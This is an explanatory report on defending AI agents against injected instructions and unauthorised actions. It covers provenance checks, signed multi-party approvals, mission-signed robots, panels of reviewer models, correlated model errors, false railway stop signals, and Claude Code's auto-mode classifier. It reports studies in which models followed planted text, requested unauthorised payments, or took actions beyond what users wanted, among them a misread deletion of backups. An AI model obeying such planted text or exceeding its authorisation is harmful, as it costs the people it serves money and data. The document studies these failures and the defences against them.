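Some designs address an earlier part of the problem by preventing outside text from deciding what the agent does, whatever that text claims. In CaMeL, the agent's permissions come from the user's request, and in FIDES, an important action can go ahead only if every input to it comes from a trusted source. A line in an invoice telling the agent to email the company's customer list would have no effect, because the user never asked for that.

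These designs check where a value came from, but not whether it is correct. A genuine invoice from a new supplier is an untrusted source, so an agent that follows the rule strictly can't use the account number on it. Pandey and colleagues compared the approaches on payments with several independent sources, using simplified versions of the other designs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a defence modelled on CaMeL and FIDES avoided unsafe payments by making no payments at all. A third defence, which used approved suppliers, known accounts and a spending limit, handled 29% of cases correctly and made unsafe payments in up to 18%. The certifier handled 98% of cases correctly and made no unsafe payments.

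The comparison favours the certifier because every value had several sources. In AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, each fact has only one source, so a system that depended on corroboration would always abstain. By the singleton theorem, abstaining is the right response when a value's only source is untrusted and there is no anchor. The certifier therefore has an advantage only on payments for which more evidence exists.

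The researchers also report that the certifier paid every legitimate supplier that was missing from the approved list, because agreement among documents made the list unnecessary. The list can be unnecessary only where several independent sources also give the account number. If only the invoice gives it, the certifier's own account rule requires a list.

The false safety warnings contained no commands, so blocking commands would not have stopped them. Zendel and colleagues tested Lakera Guard, a commercial filter that looks for instructions hidden in text. It cut the success rate of hidden instructions from 66% to 11%, but that of the false warnings only from 60% to 47%. Corroboration, in contrast, can miss an unauthorised command, because it can confirm every detail of a payment that nobody asked for. The certifier prevents this by fixing the order number and the type of action before the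 model reads its first document.

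## Signed approvals and panels of models for AI agents

A company may divide the work of making a payment among several agents. One reads the invoice, another collects the manager's approval, and a third can move money. The third agent has no contact with the manager and only receives a message that she has approved £4,800 for Harrow Tools. An attacker may have produced that message by planting text in something an earlier agent read.

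*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about a system of AI agents: who passed on the message, who may authorise the action, and who can carry it out. The paper's example is a $100 expense claim that the company has not approved. One agent may forward a message that the claim is approved without having the right to approve it. Another may have the right to sign approvals but no access to the payment tool. The agent that can use the tool may request the payment without having the right to authorise it, and the tool may or may not check for a valid approval before it pays.

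### The authority cut

In their design, an approval is a set of digital signatures. Each signature covers the claim, the exact action, the version of the record and a period of validity, so nobody can attach it to a different payment or use it after it expires. The approvals that the thieves collected at Drift had no time limit. Software at the payment tool checks the signatures and counts each signer only once. The model receives at most a description of the approval in words.

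Zhu and colleagues then ask how many signers an attacker must corrupt to produce a valid approval of a false claim. They call this number the authority cut. For an action x:

κ(x) = the smallest |Q|, where Q is any set of signers who can jointly authorise x

If the manager alone can authorise the payment, the only set is {manager} and κ = 1. If any two of A, B and C can authorise it, the sets {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} each have two members, so κ = 2. Under a simple k-of-n rule, κ equals k.

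The definition is more useful when a policy offers alternatives. Suppose a payment needs either two of three clerks or the finance director alone. The authority cut is 1, because the attacker need only compromise the director. An emergency exception to a strict rule can lower the cut in the same way.

The number depends on two assumptions: that each signer controls their own key, and that honest signers do not sign unsupported false claims. The first failed at Ronin, where one company's systems could supply all five signatures, and the second failed at Bybit, where a false display deceived honest signers.

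### What developers tell their models about relayed approvals

Developers also give their models rules about messages from other agents. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should treat an approval relayed by an agent that lacks the authority to give it as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. Authority cannot grow as one agent delegates to the next. Claude should also check consequential approvals against other available information, especially for harmful or irreversible actions, and be wary of appeals to urgency or special authority.

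Under a broader rule in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, instructions in quoted text, attached files and tool outputs carry no authority by default. A statement such as "the manager has approved this" in another agent's message is therefore only information if the message reaches the model as a tool output.

Both rules match the distinction Zhu and colleagues draw between passing on an approval and giving one. But the rules guide a model's judgement, and models differ widely in how they respond to a doubtful approval.

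### Requests that the payment tool refused

Zhu and colleagues gave four models 240 cases each in which the claim was false and the proof of approval was invalid.

| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are there by design, because the tool rejects every invalid proof, whatever the model outputs. A developer can therefore stop an unauthorised payment without first making the model reliable. This guarantee holds only if every payment passes through the check, since an agent with a second route to the bank could bypass it.

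A refusal need not end the task. After 257 refusals, the researchers gave the models an up-to-date copy of the official record, and the models chose a safe next step every time. This is encouraging, although the updated record had already given them the right answer.

The tool does not check whether the claim is true. In a separate test of 80 tasks with Llama, no false actions went through when the attacker controlled too few signers, and all of them did when the attacker controlled enough. This tested the mechanism more than models in general. Only Llama took part, because Claude and Nemotron had failed a preliminary test that screened for expected behaviour as well as correct formatting.

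Proof of identity can even make a false claim more persuasive. In 24 other tasks, the researchers compared unsigned claims with claims from an authenticated agent to which someone had delegated authority. When the claim was false, Claude and Nemotron chose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often if it came from the authenticated agent. The increase was similar when the claim was true. The models saw the same message whether the claim was true or false, so they could not tell the difference.

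Signed approvals may also block legitimate work. Under a 2-of-3 policy, Claude took the protected action in only 0.8% of cases when the claim was true. The number of required signatures does not seem to fully explain this. When attackers had corrupted two signers, Claude chose the false action in 33.3% of cases if the policy named two required signers, but in 3.3% if it accepted any two of three. Both policies have an authority cut of two, so Claude must have interpreted them differently. A company that adopts such a policy would need to test whether its agent still pays real invoices.

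All these tasks were artificial, and different experiments included different models. The percentages therefore do not measure how often agents at real companies request unauthorised payments.

### Carrying one person's approval through several agents

When a request passes through five agents, the last one needs a way to check what the person at the start agreed to. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a signed record that travels with the task. The record names the person, describes what they authorised, and can list the permitted tools and limit how many times agents may pass the task on. It expires after 24 hours by default. Each agent that delegates the task adds an entry, and each new signature covers all the earlier entries, so nobody without the signing key can alter or remove one unnoticed.

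Dalugoda works for Helixar, a company that has published software for the scheme. He cites a 2025 survey in which only one of 30 deployed agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

HDP leaves enforcement to other software, so a receiving tool must still compare the action with the recorded permission. HDP also cannot detect when a deceived agent adds a genuine entry with a misleading description of what it is doing.

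In the first version, the same key signs the person's authorisation and every agent's entry. Anyone who steals that key can write the whole chain, so ten signatures in a chain belong to one control domain and don't amount to ten independent confirmations. Dalugoda plans separate keys for the next version.

Sometimes the decision is whether an agent may run at all. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, considers an agent that has stopped because its behaviour drifted too far from an approved baseline. The agent's software prepares a statement giving the reason for the stop, the amount of drift and a fingerprint of the agent's log, but it must not reset the baseline and resume by itself. A person adds a decision to resume, refuse or recalibrate, with reasons and limits, and signs the statement and decision together. The software cannot forge this signature,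 which becomes invalid if the person later changes the evidence.

A stolen key defeats the basic version, so Fernandez adds a k-of-n version in which several people sign the same statement. In 2,000 simulated attempts to restart an agent with one stolen key, the software never accepted the result when the rule required two signers. This confirms that the software counts signers correctly, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to deceive the second signer, and both signers would be relying on evidence prepared by the same system.

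### A robot with a signed mission

An approval can set the limits of a whole task as well as authorise a single payment. Suppose a hospital operator sends a robot to take a medicine package to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera captures a notice that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The language model that plans the route changes the destination because of the notice. The new route is physically safe, so a check for collisions and excessive speed would allow it, but the operator never approved the change.

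*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a second check. Before the robot moves, the operator signs a mission that specifies the robot, the package, the permitted places and actions, the numerical limits and an expiry time. The planner may suggest any step, and ordinary software converts each one into a standard form and labels the source of every value. Text from the camera can be used to describe a corridor but not to replace a destination that the operator signed.

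One gate then compares the step with the mission, and another checks whether it is physically safe. The robot moves only if both accept. Like the two strong links in a nuclear weapon, the gates respond to different facts, so neither can replace the other. The trip to Station 103 passes the safety check but fails the mission check. A trip to Station 101 matches the mission but fails the safety check if a patient is in the way.

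If Station 101 really is closed, the robot has to wait until the operator signs a new mission. It can request one in response to the notice, but it can't go elsewhere on the strength of the notice alone.

To test whether both gates were needed, the researchers wrote 11 unauthorised actions that were physically harmless. The safety gate alone accepted all 11, as intended. The two gates together rejected all 11 and accepted seven legitimate actions.

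They then ran 240 trials with planted text meant to change the mission. In half of them, a second model rewrote the text based on the planner's replies.

| Planner | Attack text | Followed the deviation | Rejected by AuthGuard-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 |

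The planners followed the deviation 109 times, and AuthGuard-R rejected the action each time. Qwen was far easier to mislead than Claude, but this didn't affect the gate's decisions because it applies the same fixed rules to both. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary. They tested proposed actions in software and have not yet connected the system to a robot or a full simulator.

An early trial showed that signing a mission does not correct mistakes in it. The robot was supposed to return to base only if its battery was low, but the mission omitted that condition, so the gate accepted an unwanted return. When the researchers added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. An operator who signs a mission with a missing limit may not discover the mistake until someone exploits it.

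The two gates also share a weakness, since both rely on the robot's estimate of its own position. If that estimate puts the robot in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, both gates may approve an action meant for Room 101.

### Asking a panel of models

Signatures and fixed limits cannot catch a permitted action that is a bad idea. Suppose an agent that manages a database is told to free disk space. It finds a folder of backups named "active", misunderstands the name and tries to delete the only copies engineers could use to restore the database. The agent has permission to delete files, and the command is correctly written.

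He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, propose having a panel of other models vote on such a change before it takes effect. Each reviewer has a role, such as security, databases or backups, and reads the proposed change and the evidence for it. Reviewers can vote but cannot make changes themselves. The change goes ahead only if the weighted votes in favour reach a threshold and no reviewer in a critical role confidently objects. Riskier changes need a higher threshold and a larger panel.

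The unusual part is a limit on how closely the reviewers' mistakes may match. Let p be the probability that a reviewer misjudges a change, and suppose it is the same for two reviewers. If the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, then:

P(both are wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time (p = 0.1) and their mistakes are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both are wrong in 1% of cases. With ρ = 0.5 the figure is 5.5%, and with ρ = 1 it is 10%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. He and Yu estimate ρ for each pair from past decisions and exclude any combination above a set limit, which is stricter for riskier changes. Software at the final gate repeats the selection, so nobody can quietly assemble a panel of lenient reviewers.

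Limiting the correlation between any two reviewers' errors does not fully control how often a larger panel errs together. Suppose three reviewers each err 10% of the time and every pair has a correlation of zero. If all three were independent, they would all err together in 0.1% of cases. But with the same pairwise correlations, it is also possible that the third reviewer errs whenever any two do, in which case all three err together in 1% of cases. He and Yu describe a way to calculate the worst case that the pairwise figures allow, but their prototype uses observed joint failures instead.

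They tested the prototype on artificial changes to cloud systems. The results below cover 120 unsafe changes and 250 safe ones, each judged five times.

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model checking itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of different models approved about two unsafe changes in 600 attempts, whereas the model checking its own work approved about 111. The panel that used only one model did no better than self-checking, which suggests that repeated reviews by the same model added little. A typical review took 1.5 to 4.1 seconds and cost at most eight US cents on average.

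However, some of the mixed panel's improvement may come from better reviewers rather than variety. Every member of the one-model panel was a copy of a small, fast model, while the mixed panel could also draw on two of the strongest models available. A fairer test would compare the mixed panel with several copies of its best member.

Other tests suggest that variety was only part of the reason for the result. Unsafe approvals rose to 6.9% when the researchers dropped the requirement for variety, and to 14.8% when they replaced the specialist roles with generic ones. In a simulation that made the reviewers' mistakes fully correlated, the mixed panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. He and Yu wrote the scenarios and decided which changes were unsafe, so the system still needs testing on scenarios that other people have written and judged.

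The correlation limit is also hard to apply with so little data. The researchers had 100 scenarios for estimating correlations, spread over three areas of work, or about 33 each. Suppose two reviewers each err on three of those 33. The estimated correlation is −0.10 if they share no errors, 0.27 if they share one, and 0.63 if they share two. One error shared by chance could therefore determine whether the two may serve together.

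### Models that make the same mistakes

The choice of models for a panel matters less if most models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. In a second set of 349 models, where questions usually had more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

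These figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. That is the relevant measure when models vote on a value such as an account number, because two matching errors can win the vote. It may overstate the danger, since a multiple-choice question has only three wrong answers, while an account number has millions. Pandey and colleagues found no matching wrong values when models read payment documents. A vote to approve or reject has only one wrong answer, so any two mistaken reviewers agree.

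Choosing models from different companies helped only slightly. Among the 71 models, two from the same company chose the same wrong answer about two percentage points more often than two from different companies, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more. They estimated that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would pick the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. A designer who picks the best model from each leading company may therefore get a panel of models whose rare mistakes coincide.

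Kim and colleagues also had some models grade the answers of others. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. Similarly, an agent's mistake is most likely to get past a reviewer that would have made the same mistake.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, although the usual formula, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), gives 1.2.

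This figure probably overstates how dependent the models are. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Suppose several people forecast every event at around 50%, each with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If half the events happen, the correlation between any two people's errors will be 0.96, nearly all of it due to the shared outcomes. The study is therefore weaker evidence of shared mistakes than the multiple-choice results, and the three models are also old.

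The models on a panel need to be competent as well as varied. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were the right ones.

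Majority voting lowers accuracy when each reviewer is right less than half the time. If three independent reviewers are each right 45% of the time, the majority will be right only 42.5% of the time. The 45% is illustrative, since a score of 0.45 does not mean that 45% of the answers were right. A multiple-choice test would not have revealed the problem, because it ranked the models in nearly the same order as the written test but made all of them look more reliable.

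Past mistakes are also a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve. Many of the leading models are available to anyone, so an attacker can rewrite a text until every likely reviewer accepts it. He and Yu expect text that fools one model to be less likely to fool another, and they separate the evidence from the reviewers' instructions. But all the reviewers read the same evidence from the agent that proposed the change, so one false measurement could mislead even models with no shared weaknesses. He and Yu partly address this by giving each reviewer an extract from the system's own records, which trusted software fetches without going through the agent. In the backup example, that extract could show that the "active" folder holds the only copies, whatever the agent has concluded about the folder's name.

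## What a system does when confirmations disagree or never arrive

If the reviewers in the backup example disagree about the "active" folder, or the extract from the system's own records never arrives, the software leaves the folder alone. This is safe for the moment, because deleting the backups can wait until tomorrow and can't be undone. But the disk keeps filling, and abstaining could cause an outage if the disk fills completely and the database stops working.

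A system that abstains has four main options:

| Response | Safe when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the missing confirmation | Delay does little harm, as with most payments | A deadline is close, as when a reservoir is nearly full |
| Hold the last state | Conditions change slowly | Errors build up, as when a car relies on its inertial unit for ten minutes |
| Move to a safe state | One state is safe whatever is true, as shutdown usually is for a reactor | Every state can do harm, as with a dam gate in a flood |
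| Ask a person | The person has time and separate evidence | The person sees only what the system displays |

When a confirmation doesn't arrive, a system may have to try several responses before a deadline. Suppose the control room has ordered the dam gate to open and the gauge reads high, but the operator on site doesn't answer. The water is two metres below the top of the dam and rising by half a metre an hour, so it will overflow in four hours. A second operator needs an hour to get there, and the gate takes half an hour to open. The system can wait at most two and a half hours before it calls the second operator.

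The designer also has to decide what happens if the second operator never arrives. If the gate opens by itself, an attacker who has faked the order and the gauge reading only has to keep both operators away until the time runs out. A payment system that treats silence as consent after 24 hours has the same flaw. But if the gate stays shut, an attacker can make the dam overflow in a real flood by blocking the road. Neither default is safe against both attackers, so the dam needs more ways to get a confirmation, such as a third operator who lives on the other side of the river.

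### Blocking as an attack

An attacker who can't forge enough confirmations may settle for blocking the action. Under a 3-of-3 rule he needs to silence only one channel, and he may be able to do that without breaking into it, for example by jamming a radio link or keeping an approver's telephone busy. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that repeated false warnings could keep a robot stopped without causing any physical harm. Their two gates can reject a bad action, but they can't make a planner receiving false warnings propose a good one.

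Blocking can also make a later forgery easier. People who face constant refusals look for a way around them, and the exception they create may stay in place after the problem ends. At Ronin, the attackers got the fifth signature through a forgotten permission that had been granted to cope with heavy traffic.

A system can treat a run of refusals as a warning. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, one mode uses a second model, called a classifier, to block dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, the program ends. This limits how often a hijacked agent can try again, but an attacker who only wants to stop the work could in principle plant text that provokes three blocks in a row.

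A series of permitted actions can also cause a blockage. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false log entry that makes an agent restart a service over and over. The agent is allowed to restart the service, and one restart does little harm, but repeated restarts keep it unavailable.

Their software therefore counts what an agent does over a whole task. It strictly enforces any limit in the user's request, such as a maximum number of emails. It also sets a threshold for the total number of actions, which 95% of harmless past runs of similar tasks stayed within. If the agent is about to exceed the threshold, the software holds the action, asks the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. This cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of four sets of tests, and at most 1.4% succeeded on the other three.

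The threshold slows an agent down but does not stop it. After five interventions, the threshold is 7.6 times its original value, so an agent that persists can go far beyond the original limit. About one harmless task in 20 will also exceed the threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that software could ask the user when a task exceeds it, so the defence would depend partly on the user's attention.

### False stop signals on Polish railways

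Stopping usually leaves more choices open than starting, so many systems stop on one signal but need more evidence to start again. A train at 120 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 30 seconds, so if a driver sees an obstacle on the line and warns other trains by radio, the drivers of those trains can't wait half a minute for someone else to confirm it.

Poland's railways have an emergency signal, called radio-stop, that makes trains within range brake automatically. In late August 2023, unauthorised people began sending it. Poland's security agency opened an investigation after a night of disruption (Reuters, *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network*, 2023). Over that weekend, the false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions (Radio Poland, *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland*, 2023). They stopped another 25 by early afternoon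 on the following Tuesday (TVN24, *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*). Police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a serving police officer (*Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*).

Nobody had to break into a computer to stop the Polish trains, though early reports called it hacking. The signal is a short series of tones with no encryption or authentication, and a transmitter costing about $30 can send it, according to an expert quoted in Schneier's *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*. The signal can only apply the brakes. It can't change a train's route or the lights beside the track, as another expert explained in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*.

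Misuse was already common. NIK's *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), a report by Poland's state auditors, gives 440 cases in 2021, 482 in 2022 and 561 in the first nine months of 2023. Together they delayed trains by 3,839 minutes, or about 2.6 minutes per case. The delays were short because restarting follows a different rule from stopping. The head of the rail operator PKP PLK said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio-stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the signaller and the driver contact each other to check whether the alarm was real, and that if it wasn't, the trains move off within minutes.

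A signal that can prevent a collision is worth a few minutes' delay. The operator's head made this argument in Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK* and said that false signals never affected safety, but he told the NIK auditors that they could lead to potentially dangerous situations. In 2025 the security agency, ABW, accused an arrested man of stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* says this created a risk of a large-scale disaster. An attacker who can choose when and where a train stops may stop it somewhere dangerous.

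Braking can't wait for a second confirmation, so the remedy is to authenticate the first. In 2023 the plan was to move to more secure digital radio by 2025, according to Hackaday's *Polish Railways Fall Victim To Cheap Radio Attack* (2023). In January 2025 the infrastructure ministry told parliament that it could not give a completion date and that the old signal had to stay until the new radio was running (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). By February 2026 the new system was coming into use on about 1,500 kilometres of line, according to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026). That is roughly 8% of the operator's network.

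### Choosing k by cost

The Polish signal works as a 1-of-n rule because a missed stop costs far more than a false one. The same comparison can help a designer choose k for any system. Let g be the share of occasions that are genuine, F the cost of a false action and M the cost of a missed one. The average cost per occasion is then:

(1 − g) × P(false action) × F + g × P(missed action) × M

Take the earlier error rates for three channels, and suppose first that genuine and false occasions are equally frequent, so that g = ½. The halves cancel, and a 3-of-3 rule costs less than a 2-of-3 rule if:

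0.000001F + 0.142625M < 0.000298F + 0.00725M

0.135375M < 0.000297F

F > 456M

The stricter rule is therefore worth having only if a false action does more than about 456 times as much harm as a missed one. A wrongful missile launch might meet that condition, but few wrongful payments would.

Genuine occasions are often much rarer than this, so the designer multiplies 456 by g/(1 − g). If one occasion in 1,000 is genuine, the 3-of-3 rule costs less once a false action costs about half as much as a missed one. The table gives the limits for all three rules, with the cost of a missed action as a multiple of the cost of a false one. The 2-of-3 rule costs least between the two limits.

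| Genuine occasions | 3-of-3 is cheapest below | 1-of-3 is cheapest above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.0022 | 4.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.2 | 4,100 |
| 1 in 87,600 | 192 | 362,000 |

The last row describes a controller that decides every hour and faces one real emergency in ten years. Even when emergencies are that rare, 1-of-3 could be the right rule for a train's brakes if a false alarm delays the train by three minutes and a missed emergency could kill hundreds of people.

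Shared causes of error change the first limit only a little. If a tenth of each channel's errors affect all three channels, the figure of 456 rises to about 510. An attacker disrupts the calculation more seriously because he can create false occasions as often as he likes, which favours a higher k, or block a channel during a real emergency, which favours a lower one.

### Waiting for approval

Error rates don't account for the time that confirmations take. Officers with a few minutes to assess a missile warning can use only channels that report within those minutes. People are among the slower channels, and a rule that requires every confirmation can't be met until the last one arrives. Suppose each of three managers answers a request within an hour 80% of the time, independently of the others. At least two will answer within the hour about 90% of the time, but all three will do so only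 about 51% of the time.

Short waits for approval add up. If an AI agent needs 40 approvals during a task and its user takes five minutes to notice each request, the task is delayed by three hours and 20 minutes. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running any command or changing any file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

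### How carefully people read permission prompts

Claude Code's users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's account of how it built the classifier. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of commands if one in 100 were dangerous. To measure attention directly, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the test was about.

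Testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline often called approval fatigue.

In the published counts, the classifier alone let 116 dangerous commands through. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier for every command would have reduced that to 110. Testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

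These testers were working on projects that weren't their own and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own work might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers. Still, the gap is so large that it's hard to believe routine prompts offer much protection.

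### Asking only about actions that are hard to undo

One response is to ask for confirmation only before actions that matter. Claude Code's newer mode sorts actions partly by whether they can be undone. Reading a file changes nothing, so the software allows it. It also allows edits inside the user's project, because developers can normally restore earlier versions. Most other actions go to a classifier, which checks for data leaks, attempts to weaken security, and irreversible losses such as mass deletion.

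Anthropic scored harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety checks had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm of at least 7, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode and a model did the grading, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

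Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is some evidence that people take larger questions more seriously. Some of those users must have preferred another approach rather than had a concern about safety, but they had at least read the plan. Reducing the number of prompts alone may not be enough, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A useful prompt would also have to show what the action will do and whether anyone can reverse it.

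The main objection is that the system must then decide which actions are risky, and if it mistakes a risky action for a safe one, it won't ask anyone to confirm it. On 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes doesn't authorise overwriting a project's history.

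Part of that miss rate comes from requiring two confirmations before the software blocks an action. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reviews only those. Adding the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The designers accepted the extra misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

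The classifier is partly independent of the agent it checks. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. But without that context, it sometimes can't determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented.

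Whether an action can be undone also depends on facts outside the command. Uploading code to a company's private store is routine, but the same upload to a public site may be impossible to take back because strangers can copy the code within minutes. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check whether the destination is public before the upload runs, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
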